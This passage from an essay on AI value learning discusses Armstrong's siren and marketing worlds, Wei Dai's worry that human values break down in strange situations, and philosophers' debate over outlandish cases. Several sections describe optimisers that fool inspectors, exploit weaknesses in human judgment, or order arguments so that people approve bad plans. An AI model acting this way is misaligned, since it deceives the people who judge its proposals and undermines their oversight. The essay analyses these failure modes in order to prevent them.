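The argument makes it plausible that siren worlds could exist, but whether one gets the top score depends on how hard it is to fake a good world. Suppose every city plan divides the same budget between making the city good and making it look good. The winning plan spends everything on appearances if a dollar spent there always raises the inspectors' score by more than a dollar of real improvement, and everything on real improvements if it always raises the score by less. Inspectors who can be fooled can therefore still choose a good plan, as long as fooling them costs more than satisfying them. That might be true for a new bridge,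 which they can test, but probably not for the whole future of a civilization.

Hidden suffering is also less of a problem for a model of informed reflection. Fully informed people would know about the suffering, and the AI might know about it too, so an accurate model of their reflection would give the siren world a very low score. But Armstrong describes a subtler version, in which the world looks strange and slightly wrong at first. Each closer look then gives the viewer what feels like an insight into their own values, until they take every doubt as further proof of how good the world is. The viewer would sincerely report having reflected on it. To rule out this case, the AI would have to distinguish insight from manipulation.

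Armstrong's main remedy resembles quantilization. People would pick at random from all the worlds they find acceptable, because he expects merely acceptable worlds to far outnumber siren and marketing worlds. One commenter fairly objected that a world meeting a lower standard may be no better in the respects the standard ignores.

Armstrong also suggests limiting the search to the results of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which allow 2²⁵, or about 33 million, futures. He thinks so few futures are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions involves an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

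### Whether human values fail in unfamiliar conditions

People might also judge badly when nothing is hidden from them. Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

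Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could trigger such failures. It might put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking could adapt, invent something far more addictive than today's video games, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai warns that AIs trying to find out what people want most could be "searching for adversarial examples on our value functions".

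One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which a species of seemingly conscious creatures has evolved by accident. Most people have no settled view on whether the player may shut the game down, or whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. A perfect model of what people would say about these questions would reproduce whatever answers they happened to give.

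A stronger search is more likely to find a plan that people rate highly but can't judge reliably. Suppose people rate the best familiar city plan 90, and their ratings of alien plans are arbitrary, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100. If an AI considers a million plans and just 50 are alien, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of those 50 is rated above 90. An AI with a perfect model of the ratings would then pick an alien plan, and the plan's high rating would be no evidence that it was good.

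One commenter asked how a value system could be wrong about itself, since there seems to be nothing else to check it against. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value someone acquired because a cosmic ray hit their brain has less authority than one they learned as a child or can justify philosophically, and a random reaction to an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. That reply is reasonable if people would give up the reaction on reflection. If they wouldn't, it is hard to see why the reaction would be a mistake.

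Another commenter argued that the problem has no solution if people can never recognize the cases in which their values fail. If people can recognize them, the commenter argued, their complete values don't fail, and an accurate model of people would recognize those cases too. But people may recognize a failure only after years of thought or after the damage is done. A model protects them only if it predicts that later judgment, which again requires modeling informed reflection.

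The main disagreement is over how often human values fail. Dai once assumed that people had something like software bugs, which rarely cause trouble. The comparison with machine learning convinced Dai that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly all around it. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a similar comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

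A researcher who discussed the idea with Dai thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. Machine learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one people evolved in. People can also notice when a quick reaction conflicts with careful reasoning. Dai agreed that quick reactions and careful reasoning can check each other, but said both can be wrong in the same direction, and cited Nazism and cults as cases where people exploited such weaknesses in others. An AI could search for those weaknesses much harder than any human propagandist. Neither side has measured how common the failures are, so the analogy is a reason to worry but can't be used to estimate the danger.

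### What philosophers think about outlandish cases

Moral philosophers often test principles on imaginary cases, and they have long argued about whether people's reactions to the strangest cases deserve any trust. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, defends the method in general but agrees with the philosopher Jakob Elster (2011) that some stories are too fantastic for people to trust their intuitions about them.

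One of Dowding's examples comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on abortion. Seeds that grow into people drift through the air, and one gets past a defective window screen and takes root in someone's carpet. Thomson asks whether the plant has a right to stay. Dowding points out that the story doesn't specify whether these plants are really people or only resemble them, or how they interact with everyone else. Readers fill in such details differently, so nobody can be sure which details caused their reaction. Even a trustworthy reaction may not carry over to the real world, where the same features can combine in other ways. A value model would have the reverse problem, because it would have to apply judgments from ordinary life to states in which familiar things combine in unfamiliar ways.

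The argument for trusting such intuitions is that strangeness alone does not make them unreliable. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, describe a huge, seven-legged, snouted alien that lands on Earth and asks the way to the nearest library, hoping to understand a television show. The example is absurd, but it is simple and includes the facts that matter, so readers can easily see that it would be wrong to kill and eat the alien to find out whether it tastes good.

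Stoner and Swartwood argue that other cases fail because they are too intricate, leave out important facts, or require readers to imagine a mind very different from their own. Their example of the last problem is Derek Parfit's story of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. It is hard to imagine being him, but most Americans today would also struggle to imagine having been born into slavery, which really happened to many people.

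Extreme cases can even improve judgment. In *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (2025), Stoner and Swartwood use a puzzle in which a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that is empty and offers a switch. Many people wrongly think that switching makes no difference. With 100 doors, of which the host opens 98 empty ones, the advantage of switching is obvious. However, Stoner and Swartwood accept that some imaginary cases include things that most readers can't imagine.

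Their defense is convincing for single acts but less reassuring about the results of a strong search. A radically new city would be intricate, no short description could include everything that matters, and its residents might want things that nobody wants today. It would have all the features that Stoner and Swartwood blame for unreliable judgments. People also disagreed more about the reworded moral scenarios that they found confusing, and those were only a sentence or so long.

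An AI could help people judge a strange state by asking about simple parts of it, such as whether anyone in it suffers against their will. People can probably answer such questions reliably. Their answers could rule out many terrible states but might not reveal harms that arise only from how the parts combine.

### Modeling reflection instead of reaction

Optimists can reply that a capable AI can predict what people would conclude after careful thought, so it needn't copy their first impressions. Dai proposed a version of this, defining the AI's ultimate goal by the conclusions of idealized people, such as simulated humans who live together in a familiar, supportive environment where nobody can manipulate them. Running such a simulation would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If real people's values later became corrupted, a more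 powerful AI could go back to the original definition.

One researcher said that in many situations they would trust people who were there more than idealized people reasoning from a distance. Another answered that idealized people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and the first researcher accepted this. The reply still assumes that people reflecting in good conditions would reach sound views about states unlike anything they know. It also assumes that they would reach similar conclusions, or that people could agree on what to do if those conclusions differed.

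Reflection can make values worse. One commenter considered it less safe than instinct, because a grand theory of society may lead someone to endorse killing a whole class of people despite a gut feeling that it is wrong. Dai thinks instinct and reflection should check each other. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider whether philosophical arguments could drastically change an AI's own values. A model of reflection would need a criterion for which such changes count as progress.

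The AI must also not choose how people reflect based on the conclusion they would reach. Suppose people's final view of a plan depends on the order in which they hear ten arguments. An AI that picks the order can choose from about 3.6 million possibilities, and any one of them might lead people to approve a bad plan. Developers could prevent this by setting the procedure before the AI proposes any plans, or by having the AI predict the average result over many random orders. But people could still approve a plan because of a single persuasive but mistaken argument.

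To rule that out, the AI needs a way to recognize manipulation. Dai thinks this is much harder than learning to manipulate, because a manipulator can easily check whether someone has adopted the desired belief, while nobody knows exactly how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. People can recognize clear cases, such as threats and lies, and an AI could learn from those, but true statements chosen for their effect are harder to recognize as manipulation.

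### Preferring states that people can inspect and reverse

An AI could also give extra weight to states that people can examine closely and undo if they regret them. It wouldn't have to predict perfectly what people would conclude on reflection, because they could keep reflecting after the change. This would work well for the large houses in the table, since residents who got tired of driving could vote to rebuild.

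Reversibility would work badly as a safeguard against the absorbing entertainment, because residents who rate their lives at 95 have no wish to go back, even if they can. It protects people only if they can still see what is wrong with the new state. A city could keep some protection by letting people who hadn't lived under the plan help decide whether to continue it, or by asking residents beforehand which changes in themselves they would regard as warning signs.

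The reply also works only if serious faults appear while reversing them is still practical, and if the AI measures reversibility correctly. If the AI relied on how reversible a state looked to inspectors, a strong search would favor states that only looked easy to leave. A strict preference for reversible states would also exclude some permanent changes that nearly everyone would endorse, such as eradicating a deadly disease.
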